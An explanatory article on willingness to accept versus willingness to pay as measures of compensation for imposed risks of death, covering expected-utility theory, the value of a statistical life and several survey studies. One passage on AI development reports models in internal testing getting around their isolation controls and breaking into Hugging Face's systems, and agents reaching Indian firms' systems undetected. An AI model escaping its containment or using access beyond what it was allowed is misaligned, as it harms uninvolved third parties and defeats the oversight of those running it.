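# Willingness to accept and willingness to pay as measures of compensation for imposed risk

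## What do willingness to pay and willingness to accept measure?

Economists have two ways to put a money value on a risk, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from some hazard in the coming year. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most that a person who faces the risk would pay to be rid of it. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least that a person who does not yet face the risk would need to receive before agreeing to take it on. Governments use these amounts to value things that have no market price, such as cleaner air or a safer road.

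People usually want far more money to take on a risk than they would pay to remove an equal one. Whittington, Adamowicz and Lloyd-Smith (2016) write in *Asking Willingness-to-Accept Questions in Stated Preference Surveys* that economists have known for decades of "strikingly large differences" between the two amounts in surveys, laboratory experiments and field experiments. The differences are larger than standard economic theory can explain, and Hammitt (2015) writes in *Implications of the WTP–WTA Disparity for Benefit–Cost Analysis* that this raises the question of which measure an analyst should use.

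Someone deciding whether to buy a smoke alarm can ignore the distinction, since she only has to decide how much she is willing to pay to reduce her risk. The distinction matters when somebody else creates the risk. If a firm is about to expose a town to a new hazard and a legislature wants it to compensate the residents, the amount the firm owes depends on whether the legislature uses willingness to pay or willingness to accept.

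The size of the gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay does not settle which measure should be used to set compensation. Suppose residents ask three times as much to accept the hazard as they would pay to remove it. They may have misunderstood the survey, in which case the firm has no obvious reason to pay for their mistake. They may also believe that nobody should put their lives at risk without asking them, which is much harder to dismiss. Whoever sets compensation therefore needs to find out separately how large the gap is, what causes it, and whether that cause deserves any weight.

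### Four questions about one change in risk

WTP is the most a person would give up to obtain an improvement, such as the removal of a risk. WTA is the least a person would accept in return for a worsening, such as a new risk. At either amount, the person is indifferent between making the trade and not making it. Someone whose WTP to remove a risk is $1,000 gains if she pays $900, loses if she pays $1,100, and is no better or worse off if she pays $1,000.

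These definitions cover the two questions at the start, but a person can also pay to prevent a worsening or accept money instead of an improvement. Whittington and colleagues describe all four cases for changes in health, and the table applies their scheme to risk. In the table, W(y, r) is a person's well-being when she has income y and an annual chance of death r, and Δ is the change in that chance, here 1 in 10,000.

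| Question | Measure | The sum that answers it | What the person has a right to |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would you pay for a reduction in your risk? | WTP | W(y − WTP, r − Δ) = W(y, r) | Her present risk, and nothing better |
| What would you accept to let your risk increase? | WTA | W(y + WTA, r + Δ) = W(y, r) | Her present risk, and nothing worse |
| What would you pay to prevent an increase? | WTP | W(y − WTP, r) = W(y, r + Δ) | Only the higher risk |
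| What would you accept to forgo a reduction? | WTA | W(y + WTA, r) = W(y, r − Δ) | The lower risk |

The last column lists the person's entitlement, which is the situation she has a right to and the baseline for counting her losses and gains. The right-hand side of each equation is that situation, and the left-hand side is the other situation plus or minus the money that makes it just as good for her. Economists call the sums in the first two rows "compensating variation", which holds her at her present well-being, and those in the last two "equivalent variation", which holds her at the well-being she would have after the change.

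Suppose a chemical works that wants to open beside a village would add 1 in 10,000 to each villager's annual chance of death. An official could ask a villager what she would pay to prevent this. That question makes sense only if the works has the right to impose the risk unless someone pays it not to, so the official has granted it that right before she names a figure. If she instead has a right to her present level of safety, the works has to offer her enough to get her agreement. The emissions and the estimated risk are the same in both cases, and only the holder of the right differs.

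Carson and colleagues write in *Contingent Valuation* that whether WTP or WTA is the appropriate measure depends on the property right to the good. This is the usual view among economists, but it leaves open who ought to hold the right when a risk is new and the law does not address it. That is a legal and moral question that a valuation survey cannot answer.

What a person regards as hers may also differ from what the state recognises as hers. Whittington and colleagues imagine a government that once promised everyone free piped water and never delivered it. Three quarters of the population have given up waiting and now regard piped water as a gain, for which they would pay something. The remaining quarter still regard it as their right. For them the new pipes would only make up for a loss, so the appropriate question is how much they would accept to go without, and their answers would be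 much higher. If the government added the two sets of answers together, each person in the minority would count for more than each person in the majority, purely because they framed the project differently. Whittington and colleagues suggest that the government might well decide this was unfair to the majority.

This kind of mismatch can also spoil a survey. People asked how much they would pay to avoid a loss may reject the question because they do not believe they should have to pay. An analyst who records that response as a WTP of zero mistakes an objection about rights for indifference to danger.

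Officials often drop the distinction in practice. In its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, the US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA (2024), prefers WTP as the measure of benefits but uses the term for both measures to keep the presentation simple. It does so because the guidelines mostly deal with policies that reduce pollution, and because economists generally expect the two sums to be almost equal when they are small relative to a household's wealth and substitutes are available. *Valuation of Health Risks*, an encyclopedia article, also predicts near-equality for the very small changes in the chance of death that most regulations cause. Using one term for both is harmless when the sums are close, but when people would ask several times their WTP to accept a new hazard, it hides most of the disagreement about money.

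### The value of a statistical life

Sums such as $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk are hard to compare with sums for risks of other sizes, so economists convert them into a common rate. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their chance of death, expressed per expected death. The conversion is one division:

$1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10,000,000

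The same calculation applies to a group. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying that year, they pay $10 million in total, and on average one fewer of them dies. The life saved is called "statistical" because nobody knows whose it is.

The term "value of a statistical life" misleads people. The EPA tells its analysts not to write "value of life" because the figure describes a trade between money and small changes in the risk of death. It is a poor guide to how people would treat large risks. A woman who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death has not agreed to die for $10 million, and she very likely could not raise $10 million to escape certain death.

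The VSL also depends on whether she was asked for her WTP or her WTA. If the same woman wanted $3,000 to take on an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death (another invented figure), the same division would give a VSL of $30 million. Both numbers are correct. A VSL is therefore incomplete without a statement of which measure it came from, at least where WTP and WTA differ.

Governments base their figures partly on people's behaviour. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than otherwise similar safe ones, and economists infer from the extra pay how much money workers want for the extra risk. The EPA combines these wage studies with surveys to arrive at its recommended VSL. Workers have at least some choice about the job, but people who live downwind of a chemical works may have had no choice about the risk. The EPA lists voluntariness among the features of a risk that might change its value, but it applies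 a single VSL to every case, partly because it finds the evidence on such features inconclusive.

The other source is the stated-preference survey, in which people say what they would pay, accept or choose in a described situation. Researchers might describe a screening programme that cuts the annual chance of death from a cancer from 5 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000, name a price, and ask respondents whether they would pay it. For a new hazard, they might ask whether respondents would rather stop the project or take a stated sum and let it go ahead. A survey can describe any of the four trades in the table, while no market offers all of them. The drawback is that respondents usually don't pay or receive the sums they are asked about.

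Most surveys ask about WTP. A panel of experts advising the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration recommended this in 1993, calling WTP the "conservative choice" because it gave the lower number. Whittington and colleagues find this reasoning odd, since the panel never explained why anyone should want a lower number, and a low estimate can be wrong. They also give better reasons for avoiding WTA questions. Respondents have little incentive to reveal the true minimum they would take. More of them protest or decline to answer, and some see the offer as a bribe. Governments that don't intend to pay compensation also don't want interviewers to raise the subject. In South Asia, people have moved to the sites of announced dams to claim compensation when the reservoir floods their homes.

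As a result, researchers know more about how much people would pay for greater safety than about how much they would accept to face more danger. This is a problem for anyone trying to compensate people for a new risk, because willingness to accept may be the relevant measure.

### Payment before anyone knows who will be harmed

WTA for a risk applies to ex ante compensation, which is payment for exposure to a risk, made before anyone knows whether harm will follow. Compensation usually comes after an injury, when a court or an insurer works out what the injury was worth. In the village example, the works would pay every villager when it opened. Most would keep the money and never be harmed. The few who died would have been paid for the risk they ran, at the price they set before they knew the outcome.

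Court awards do not provide this price. The EPA warns analysts against using jury awards to value risks, because a jury already knows the outcome, unlike a person facing a small probability of harm. Juries may also add a punitive amount to deter others, and the cases they hear are not typical, since most parties settle. When the risk is fatal, a payment made afterward cannot reach the person who died.

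Ordinary cost-benefit analysis also does not require anyone to pay compensation. The EPA applies the Kaldor-Hicks test, which a policy passes if those who gain from it could fully compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. A policy can therefore pass even if the people who bear its risks receive nothing.

### Risks from AI development

An imposed risk is a chance of harm that one party creates for others who have not agreed to it. AI developers create such risks. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models that OpenAI was testing internally got around their isolation controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had not agreed to be part of the test. Outsiders may not notice such an intrusion, and people cannot bargain over a risk they do not know about. The Indian Express,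 in *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, reported that AI agents had reached the systems of several Indian organisations during research and evaluation work, and that none of them had detected it. The developers discovered this in their own reviews and told the Indian authorities.

These incidents are evidence that AI developers can expose third parties to harm without asking them. The harm in both cases was unauthorised access to computers and data, so they are a poor guide to the probability that an AI system will one day kill large numbers of people. Pricing that danger in the way set out above requires a probability of death as well as a VSL, and the probability has to come from other evidence.

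## How far apart should the two measures be in standard economic theory?

Standard economic theory treats a decision about risk as a choice between gambles. Each possible outcome has a utility, a number that represents how good it would be for the person choosing. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The theory assumes that people choose as if they calculated these sums and picked the gamble with the highest one. If someone's choices fit the theory, an analyst who knows how much she values money and how much she values being alive can work out both her WTP and her WTA.

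Let u(w) be a person's utility of being alive with wealth w, and let her utility of being dead be 0, however much money she leaves behind. This assumption fits someone with no heirs, such as the "lone bachelor" that Linnerooth (1975) uses in *A Critique of Recent Modelling Efforts* to explain three early models of the value of life.

Suppose this person faces a single chance Δ of dying and no other danger. Her expected utility is (1 − Δ)u(w), since she gets u(w) if she lives and nothing if she dies. If she pays to remove the risk, she is certain to live but has less money. The most she would pay makes the two situations equally good:

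u(w − WTP) = (1 − Δ)u(w)

Now suppose she is safe, and somebody offers her money to take on the same risk. She gives up a certain u(w) for a chance 1 − Δ of being alive and richer. The least she would take solves:

(1 − Δ)u(w + WTA) = u(w)

A person's WTP can't exceed her wealth, but her WTA has no such limit. Compensation also benefits her only if she survives, which becomes important when the risk of death is large.

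### A worked example

An analyst needs a formula for u to get numbers from these equations. One illustrative choice is u(w) = 1 − c/w, where w is the woman's wealth, currently $2 million, and c is $333,333. Under this formula, more money always makes her better off, but each extra dollar helps less than the last, and her utility never reaches 1 however rich she becomes. At her current wealth, c/w is one sixth, so her utility is 5/6.

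A small chance Δ of dying lowers her utility by Δ × 5/6, and one extra dollar raises it by c/w², which is 1/12,000,000. Dividing the first by the second gives Δ × $10 million, the amount for which she would trade the risk, so her VSL is $10 million.

For WTP, putting the formula into the first equation gives c/(w − WTP) = (1 + 5Δ)/6, so she would be left with $2,000,000/(1 + 5Δ). For WTA, the second equation gives c/(w + WTA) = (1 − 6Δ)/(6(1 − Δ)), so she would end up with $2,000,000 × (1 − Δ)/(1 − 6Δ). Comparing each of these with the $2 million she started with gives:

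WTP = $10,000,000 × Δ/(1 + 5Δ)

WTA = $10,000,000 × Δ/(1 − 6Δ)

The top of each fraction is what an official would get by multiplying the VSL by the risk. The bottom is a correction that lowers WTP and raises WTA.

| Chance of death | WTP | WTA | WTA/WTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $999.50 | $1,000.60 | 1.001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9,950 | $10,060 | 1.01 |
| 1% | $95,238 | $106,383 | 1.12 |
| 10% | $666,667 | $2,500,000 | 3.75 |
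| 15% | $857,143 | $15,000,000 | 17.5 |
| 1 in 6 | $909,091 | No finite sum | Infinite |

At a risk of 1 in 10,000, her willingness to accept and willingness to pay differ by $1.10, which is too little for any survey to detect. The ratio of the first to the second doesn't reach 3 until the risk is almost 9%. If the risk is one in six or higher, no amount of money would persuade her to accept it.

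The choice of utility formula barely affects the top rows of the table, but it heavily affects the bottom rows. Take a second woman, also with $2 million, whose utility is the fifth root of her wealth. Her VSL is also $10 million, and for a 1 in 10,000 risk her WTP is $999.80 and her WTA is $1,000.30, so a researcher who asked only about small risks could not tell her from the first woman. At a 10% risk, she would accept $1.4 million, while the first woman would want $2.5 million. She would accept about $3 million at one in six and about $62 million at 50%, while the first woman would refuse any amount at either risk. Evidence about small risks is therefore a very poor guide to what people would need to accept large ones, even if they follow the theory perfectly.

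WTA and WTP are nearly equal for small changes in risk under much more general assumptions. In *The Value of Changes in the Probability of Death or Injury*, Jones-Lee (1974) assumed only that a person is averse to financial risk, prefers more wealth to less and living to dying, and has smooth utility functions. The person may also care about the money they leave to others. The sum that compensates them then changes smoothly as their risk rises or falls from its present level, so for very small changes they trade money for risk at the same rate in both directions. For larger changes, WTA is always above WTP. In *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987) model injuries from household chemicals and likewise take buying and selling prices to reflect the same rate when the change in risk is small enough.

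The assumption most open to question is smoothness, which rules out any sudden change in how much a person cares about risk at the level she currently bears. Theories of loss aversion reject this assumption.

### The income effect

The gap in the table comes from the income effect, which is how much a person's WTP for something rises when she has more money. Paying to remove a risk makes her poorer, while being paid to take one on makes her richer. Each further dollar matters less to her when she is richer, so she needs more dollars to accept the risk than she would pay to remove it.

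Robert Sugden found a simple way to express this, which Horowitz and McConnell (2000), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay and the Income Effect*, use to test the theory. Imagine that the first woman in the example has accepted $2.5 million to take on a 10% risk. She now has $4.5 million and faces the risk. How much would she pay to be rid of it? She would pay exactly $2.5 million, because that takes her back to where she started, and by definition she was indifferent between the two situations. So a person's WTA is the same as the WTP she would have if she were richer by the amount of her WTA. The whole gap is the difference that this extra money makes to her WTP, and a little algebra gives:

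income effect = 1 − WTP/WTA

The income effect here is how much WTP rises for each extra dollar, averaged over the sum she accepts. For the 1 in 10,000 risk in the table, it is about a tenth of a cent, which is easy to believe.

Suppose someone would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk and wants $3,000 to take it on. If she follows the theory, making her $3,000 richer must triple what she would pay to remove the risk, so she would spend 67 cents of every extra dollar on this. If her wealth is $2 million, a 0.15% increase would raise her WTP by 200%. Hardly anybody behaves like this, and people could not behave like this about many things at once, because the amounts they would spend from each extra dollar cannot total more than a dollar.

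Robert Willig (1976), in *Consumer's Surplus without Apology*, had already worked out how small the gap should be for changes in the price of an ordinary good. Economists usually measure the benefit of a lower price by the consumer's surplus, which is the area between the demand curve and the price. Willig set upper and lower limits on how far this area could be from either of the two exact measures. His limits depend on the size of the surplus relative to income, and on the income elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which demand rises when income rises by 1%. As a rule of thumb:

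(WTA − WTP)/surplus ≈ income elasticity × surplus/income

With an elasticity of 1 and a surplus equal to a thousandth of income, the gap is about 0.1%. Willig concluded that economists could usually ignore the difference, because errors in estimating the demand curve would be larger.

His result does not apply directly to safety, because nobody buys protection from a neighbouring chemical works by the unit. Alan Randall and John Stoll extended it in 1980 to goods that come in fixed quantities. The formula keeps the same form, but the elasticity describes how fast the value of one more unit rises with income. For the first woman in the example, whose value of safety rises faster with wealth than most people's, this elasticity is 2.2. With her wealth in place of income, the formula gives a gap of $1.10 for a 1 in 10,000 risk, which is correct. For a 10% risk, it gives $1.1 million, but the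 true gap is about $1.8 million. The approximation is accurate only when the sums are small relative to a person's wealth.

### Goods that money cannot replace

Many economists read Randall and Stoll as having shown that WTP and WTA should be close for public goods too. Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, disagreed. The elasticity in their formula, he showed, is a ratio:

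income elasticity of demand ÷ elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily other goods can replace this one. The ratio and the gap are small when replacement is easy, but the ratio can be very large when other goods can hardly replace this one, even if the income elasticity is ordinary.

Compensation works by letting people buy something else. Someone who loses a bus pass can spend the money on taxis, but someone who loses her sight can buy many pleasant things and still find none that does what her eyes did. Her WTP to save her sight cannot exceed what she owns, while her WTA to lose it might be far more than that, or no sum might be enough. *Loss of Substitutability* likewise finds that imperfect substitution can make the compensation infinite in the standard model.

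Experiments give this idea some support. Shogren, Shin and Kliebenstein (1994), in *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, found that the two measures converged for candy bars and coffee mugs, which have close substitutes, but not for a reduction in health risk, even when people took part in repeated markets. *Experiments on the Difference between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1993), however, reports that the presence of a substitute narrowed the gap without closing it. Substitution seems to matter, but something else also contributed to the gap in at least some of these experiments.

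It is hard to see how a lack of substitutes could explain a large gap when the risk of death is small. Nothing can replace a person's life, but other goods can easily make up for a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing it. Guria, Leung and colleagues (2005), in *The Willingness to Accept Value of Statistical Life*, point out that most people know travelling by car is riskier than travelling by public transport, and many drive anyway because it is quicker and more comfortable.

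Hanemann's explanation needs a low elasticity of substitution for safety to account for a large gap, but Horowitz and McConnell say economists have almost no evidence on that elasticity. They see this as the explanation's main weakness, since it makes the explanation difficult to refute. Surveys can still test it using Sugden's relation, which holds whatever the elasticity is. If poor substitutes are behind a large gap, the relation implies that WTP must also rise steeply with income.

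Horowitz and McConnell made this check on 201 experiments from 45 studies. For health and safety, the ratios in those experiments imply that people would spend 90 cents of an extra dollar on the item, and that a 1% rise in income would raise their WTP by about 80%. Researchers who compared richer and poorer respondents in the same studies found that a 1% higher income went with a WTP less than 0.5% higher, and often not clearly higher. People report their incomes inaccurately, which would make the measured effect too small, but Horowitz and McConnell doubt that this could account for such a large discrepancy. Their test is strong evidence that the standard model, with or without good substitutes, does not explain the gaps that researchers usually find.

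The test covers the kinds of goods and risks used in surveys, so it does not show that Hanemann was wrong about a 10% or 20% chance of death. The substitution problem is real for risks that large, because a person would need a great improvement in the rest of her life to make up for the danger, and money may not be able to buy one.

### When no sum is enough

A person who refuses every offer may look irrational, or at least unwilling to take the question seriously. Expected utility theory does not support that judgement. Suppose there is a limit, U, to how good money could make her life. Even with unlimited wealth, taking the risk would give her an expected utility of no more than (1 − Δ)U. If that is no better than the u(w) she already has, no finite payment can be enough. She therefore refuses every sum whenever:

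Δ ≥ 1 − u(w)/U

In the worked example, U is 1 and u(w) is 5/6, so she refuses any sum for a risk of one in six or more. She already has most of the utility that money could give her, and gaining the rest would not make up for a risk that large. Her preferences are consistent, and she would still sell a 1 in 10,000 risk for $1,000.60.

The second woman, with the fifth-root formula, has no such limit. Enough money can compensate her for any risk short of certain death, though the sums soon become absurdly large. It is hard to test which formula better describes real people, since researchers cannot offer anyone $62 million to accept a 50% chance of dying.

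If death is certain, the formula no longer matters. Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, argues that no finite sum could compensate someone for immediate death, "simply because money is no good to him when he is dead". He sets bequests aside, but someone who wants to provide for her children may accept risks she would otherwise refuse. If the largest possible bequest were worth half as much to the first woman as her own life with unlimited wealth, she would start refusing every sum at a risk of death of one in three instead of one in six.

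The risk a person already faces also matters. *The Economic Value of Changing Mortality Probabilities* (Weinstein, Shepard and Pliskin, 1980) concludes that there is no unique value per life saved, partly because WTP depends on the initial probability of death. In the model here, the payment a person requires depends on the share of her remaining chance of survival that she would lose. An extra 10 percentage points of risk takes away about a tenth of that chance for a healthy adult, but a fifth for someone who already has a 50% chance of dying. At that higher initial risk, the first woman would refuse any payment. WTP rises too. In Linnerooth's model, the rate a person would pay for a small improvement in her chance of survival increases without limit as that chance falls toward zero, since she has little reason to save money that she will probably not live to spend.

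Broome objects to putting a finite price on a small risk of death, because no finite sum would compensate a person for certain death. He imagines a project that will kill several people, whose names a computer has already placed in a sealed box. While the box stays shut, everybody has only a small chance of being on the list and will accept a modest payment. If officials opened it, the people named would refuse any payment. Broome thinks the modest payments take unfair advantage of people's ignorance, and that the project's true monetary cost was infinite from the start.

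The payments do not compensate the people who die. But people accept risks of death for themselves all the time, when they drive to work or take a dangerous job, and they have to decide without knowing the outcome. Their willingness to accept (WTA) is the price of the risk as it stands when they decide.

An infinite WTA does not mean that a life is infinitely valuable. Broome compares money with roses. No number of roses could make up for a serious loss, but this only shows that roses are a poor measure of such losses. He thinks that a test based on compensation cannot decide whether a project that will kill someone is wrong, not that every such project must be wrong.

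### The benchmark

Guria and colleagues put the theoretical difference between WTA and WTP at a few percent at most when the change in risk is worth only a small part of a person's wealth. In the illustration, the difference is about a tenth of 1% for a risk of 1 in 10,000. If people ask three times as much to take on such a risk as they would pay to remove it, neither the income effect nor a lack of substitutes can plausibly explain the gap. The cause must lie in the survey or in some feature of people's preferences that standard theory leaves out.

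At a 10% or 20% risk of death, a ratio of three or a refusal to accept any sum could come from a well-informed person who isn't loss-averse and doesn't object to how the risk came about. The theory permits these answers but doesn't require them, as the second woman's $3 million for a one in six risk shows.

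## How much more do people demand to take on a risk than they would pay to remove it?

In *Toward a Positive Theory of Consumer Choice* (1980), the economist Richard Thaler posed two questions about a disease that kills quickly and painlessly. First, if you have been exposed to the disease and have a 1 in 1,000 chance of having caught it, what is the most you would pay for a cure? Second, what is the least you would accept to volunteer for research that carries the same chance of catching it, if you could not buy the cure? Thaler gave $200 and $10,000 as a typical pair of answers.

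The second sum is 50 times the first. Dividing each by the risk gives a VSL of $200,000 from the payment and $10 million from the compensation. At this level of risk, the first woman in the earlier worked example would ask for only about 1% more than she would pay. *Richard Thaler and the Rise of Behavioral Economics*, a review of Thaler's work, describes the question as his first encounter with the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it.

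Thaler offered the two sums as an illustration, not as the result of a formal survey. They show that the gap can be enormous for some people, but not how large it usually is.

### The disease question in 2025

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, have since put a version of Thaler's question to a much larger group, 2,058 people in the United States. Their main aim was to provide data for testing whether language models can imitate individuals. Each person saw one of three versions of the problem and chose one of ten amounts, from $10 to "$5,000,000 or more".

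In one version, you were exposed to a rare and fatal virus at the movies last week, and you have a 1 in 1,000 chance of developing the disease. An injection would stop it, but there are very few doses and they go to the highest bidder. In the second, scientists at a medical school want volunteers to test a vaccine that carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving them the disease. In the third, you were again exposed at the movies, but your risk is 4 in 1,000 and the injection only lowers it to 3 in 1,000.

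Toubia and colleagues report averages in steps on the ladder rather than in dollars. The last column of the table gives rough dollar equivalents for the first set of averages, interpolated between the steps.

| Question | Average step | Average step when asked again | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay to remove a risk of 1 in 1,000 | 3.27 | 3.23 | $1,900 |
| Be paid to take on a risk of 1 in 1,000 | 6.82 | 7.24 | $210,000 |
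| Pay to cut a risk from 4 to 3 in 1,000 | 2.20 | 2.20 | $160 |

On this reading, people wanted roughly 110 times as much to take on the risk as they would pay to remove it. The figure is crude, because the steps are uneven and a few people near the top of the ladder would dominate any average in dollars. But the direction is secure. When the same people answered the same version again about two weeks later, the gap was slightly wider.

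The ladder also had no step for people who would refuse any sum. They had to choose "$5,000,000 or more", as did anyone who would have volunteered for exactly $5 million, so the averages don't show how many people would have refused any amount.

The third version offers the same reduction in risk as the first, 1 in 1,000, yet people would pay only about a twelfth as much for it, whereas standard theory predicts that the person in more danger would pay slightly more. People seem to pay a large premium to eliminate a risk altogether. The volunteer starts with no risk from the virus, so the fair comparison for her answer is with the first version, where the injection brings the risk back to zero. Comparing it with the third version instead would give a ratio of more than 1,300.

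Even in the fair comparison, the two cases differ in more than whether the risk is added or removed. The moviegoer is already in danger because of an accident and can only improve the situation, while the volunteer is safe and would have to go to a laboratory and let someone endanger her. If she died, she would have brought it on herself for money. She might also ask for more because she distrusts vaccine experiments, or for less because she admires research that could save lives.

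Another question in the same survey suggests that the vaccine matters. Toubia and colleagues asked people to imagine a flu that gave them a 10% chance of dying, and a vaccine that would protect them from it but had a 5% chance of killing them. About 45% would refuse the vaccine, although this doubles their chance of death. Someone who would refuse it would presumably want extra money for the injection in Thaler's problem too. That extra money would compensate her for the way the risk comes about, and it would inflate the ratio even if she weighed gains and losses of safety equally.

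The disease question is therefore a poor measure of the gap. It also doesn't involve imposed risk, because nobody chose to expose the moviegoer and the volunteer can refuse.

### Household chemicals in Greensboro

Viscusi and colleagues kept the situation the same and changed only the risk. They hired interviewers to recruit people at a shopping mall and a hardware store in Greensboro, North Carolina. All 1,519 people in the sample used the kind of product they were asked about, either an insecticide or a toilet bowl cleaner. The brands were fictitious, but the bottles had professionally printed labels and looked like ordinary goods.

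Each person examined one product and was told its price, which was $10 for the insecticide and $2 for the cleaner. The interviewer explained that misuse could cause two kinds of injury, each of which happened 15 times for every 10,000 bottles. The interviewer told people without young children that the insecticide could poison them through inhalation or through the skin, or that the cleaner could burn their eyes or give off a poisonous gas when mixed with bleach. For parents of children under five, one of the two injuries was the poisoning of a child.

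The first five questions asked how much more people would pay for a safer version. The interviewers corrected any respondents who thought their purchase would also protect other households, so that the answers would reflect only their own household's safety. A cut of 5 per 10,000 in both injuries was worth between $0.65 and $1.84 a bottle, depending on the product and the injuries.

Many of these answers made sense. People would pay more to avoid the serious insecticide injuries than the milder ones from the cleaner, and parents put the highest value on preventing a child's poisoning. The average payments implied values from $610 for preventing one eye burn to $2,860 for preventing one child's poisoning by insecticide. People would also pay less for each further reduction, as theory predicts, except the last. Three of the four groups valued removing the final 5 injuries of each kind more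 than removing the first 5, and the fourth valued them equally. The same premium for complete safety appeared in the disease question.

The sixth question asked about a more dangerous version of the product. In early trials of the survey, Viscusi and colleagues had raised both injury risks by 5 per 10,000, and almost everybody refused to buy the product at any price. They settled on an increase of 1 per 10,000, from 15 to 16 for each injury. The interviewer asked what discount people would want and, if a free bottle was not enough, how much they would need to be paid to use it.

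Between 61.5% and 77.2% still refused, depending on the group. The table shows these refusals and the average sum among the people who named one. It also gives the ratio for each pair of injuries, calculated using WTP per unit of risk, which is one-fifth of what people would pay for a cut of 5 per 10,000.

| Injuries | Refused any sum | WTA for a rise of 1 | WTP per 1, from a cut of 5 | WTA/WTP |
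|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecticide: inhalation and skin poisoning | 77.2% | $2.86 | $0.208 | 13.8 |
| Insecticide: inhalation and child poisoning | 68.1% | $3.19 | $0.368 | 8.7 |
| Cleaner: eye burns and gassing | 61.5% | $5.52 | $0.130 | 42.5 |
| Cleaner: gassing and child poisoning | 74.3% | $1.28 | $0.198 | 6.5 |

Viscusi and colleagues call this a reference risk effect: people give more weight to a rise in risk above the level they are used to than to an equal fall. A shopper who is used to 15 injuries per 10,000 bottles asks far more to go from 15 to 16 than she would pay to go from 16 to 15, even though both changes cover the same range of risk. In this survey, the level people were supposedly used to was a figure the interviewer had announced a few minutes earlier, so if they did treat it as normal, they did so within minutes.

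The ratios in the table are much less exact than they look because they leave out everyone who refused any sum, which is most of the sample in every group. A refusal is the highest possible WTA, so including these people would raise the ratios. With them included, the median WTA in Greensboro has no finite value.

The averages are also biased in the other direction. Those for WTA cover only "positive responses", which seems to exclude anyone who would have taken the more dangerous bottle without a discount, while those for WTP include people who would pay nothing. It is unclear how many shoppers would have asked for no discount, but probably few, since most of the others wouldn't take the bottle even for free.

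Sometimes very few people named a sum. If everyone in each group answered, about 36 parents put a finite price on the extra risk from the insecticide, and about 47 on the risk from the cleaner. One or two very large demands could greatly change an average from so few people. The ratio of 42.5 comes from a bigger group, about 212 people, but it is suspicious because they asked for the most money to accept the two injuries that respondents had valued least. They wanted the $2 bottle free and another $3.52 on top.

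The comparison is also difficult because the two changes differ in size. The calculation assumes that removing 1 injury per 10,000 is worth a fifth as much as removing 5, but the respondents' other answers cast doubt on this. When the interviewers doubled the reduction from 5 to 10, people raised their offers by only 24% to 32%. They may have been paying for a safer bottle without much regard for how much safer it was. If so, they might have offered nearly as much for a reduction of 1 as for 5.

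At the extreme, people would pay the full $1.04 to remove a single inhalation and skin poisoning per 10,000, and likewise for the other pairs. The four ratios would then fall to their lower limits of 2.8, 1.7, 8.5 and 1.3. The true ratios are probably between these and the ones in the table. Even at the lower limits, the people who named a price asked for more than they would pay, but a ratio of 1.3 is a much smaller gap than a ratio of 6.5.

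Respondents may also have misjudged the risk. Perry-Duxbury, van Exel and Brouwer (2019), in *How to value safety in economic evaluations in health care?*, note that people tend to overestimate small probabilities, and that correcting for this strongly affects estimates of what they would pay to reduce health risks. Viscusi and colleagues suggest that people may perceive a rise of 1 in 10,000 as a bigger change than a fall of 1 in 10,000, but leave the question to later experiments. If they do, part of the gap comes from a mistake about probability, and the shoppers might withdraw some of their demands if the risks were explained more clearly.

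The refusals are harder to interpret than the prices. In the standard model, refusing every sum makes sense only for a large risk, so people should accept some sum, probably a small one, for an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of an injury that would most likely heal. But a shopper loses nothing by refusing a more dangerous toilet cleaner, because she can keep buying the one she has. She may also wonder why any manufacturer would sell a more dangerous version, or think that a few dollars are not worth the bother of finding out. Her refusal is good evidence that she wouldn't buy the product, but weaker evidence that she would turn down $1,000 to use it.

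Viscusi and colleagues say that they designed the survey to test ideas about how people value risk, not to estimate how large those values are in the population. Their results are much better evidence that a gap exists than for any particular estimate of its size.

### Road accidents in New Zealand

Guria and colleagues avoided several of these problems in a 1997–98 road safety survey by New Zealand's Land Transport Safety Authority. Interviewers visited people at home for about 45 to 50 minutes and spent the first half preparing them. They asked respondents to think about different injuries, told them the average road risk in their region, and helped them judge how their own household compared. Respondents also considered what else they could buy with sums between $20 and $5,000 (in 1998 New Zealand dollars) and practised answering in the format the survey used.

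Respondents then had to imagine that their household was moving to one of two areas. Area X had the same road safety and cost of living as their current area. Area Y was cheaper, but everybody in the household would have a 20% higher risk of death or injury on the roads. The researchers made the move compulsory because reasons to stay put, such as friends and the cost of moving, could have distorted the answers. They described the risk as a percentage because many people struggle with figures such as 3 in 100,000.

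A laptop showed the two areas with a difference in living costs of $20, $100 or $400 a year, chosen at random. The program then increased the difference if the respondent preferred the safer area, or reduced it if she preferred the cheaper one, until she found it hard to choose. The saving at that point was her household's WTA for the extra risk. The WTP question worked the same way, except that the second area was safer and more expensive. Half the sample considered a risk 20% lower, and the other half one 50% lower.

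The method has a few advantages over the Greensboro survey. Respondents never had to name a price unprompted or bargain with anyone, and the two questions had the same form. For half of the sample, the increase and decrease in risk were also the same size. Guria and colleagues found no sign that the starting sum or the order of the questions affected the answers. Median WTP also rose with the size of the risk reduction, from $275 for a 20% reduction to $600 for a 50% reduction, close to the $688 that strict proportionality would give.

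The gap was still large among the 510 people who considered equal changes in risk. Their median WTA was $2,250 and their median WTP was $275, a ratio of 8.2. About 28% would have taken the extra risk for $400 a year or less, while 29% wanted more than $5,000. Only 7% would have paid more than $5,000 for the same improvement in safety, and 89 people would have paid no more than $10.

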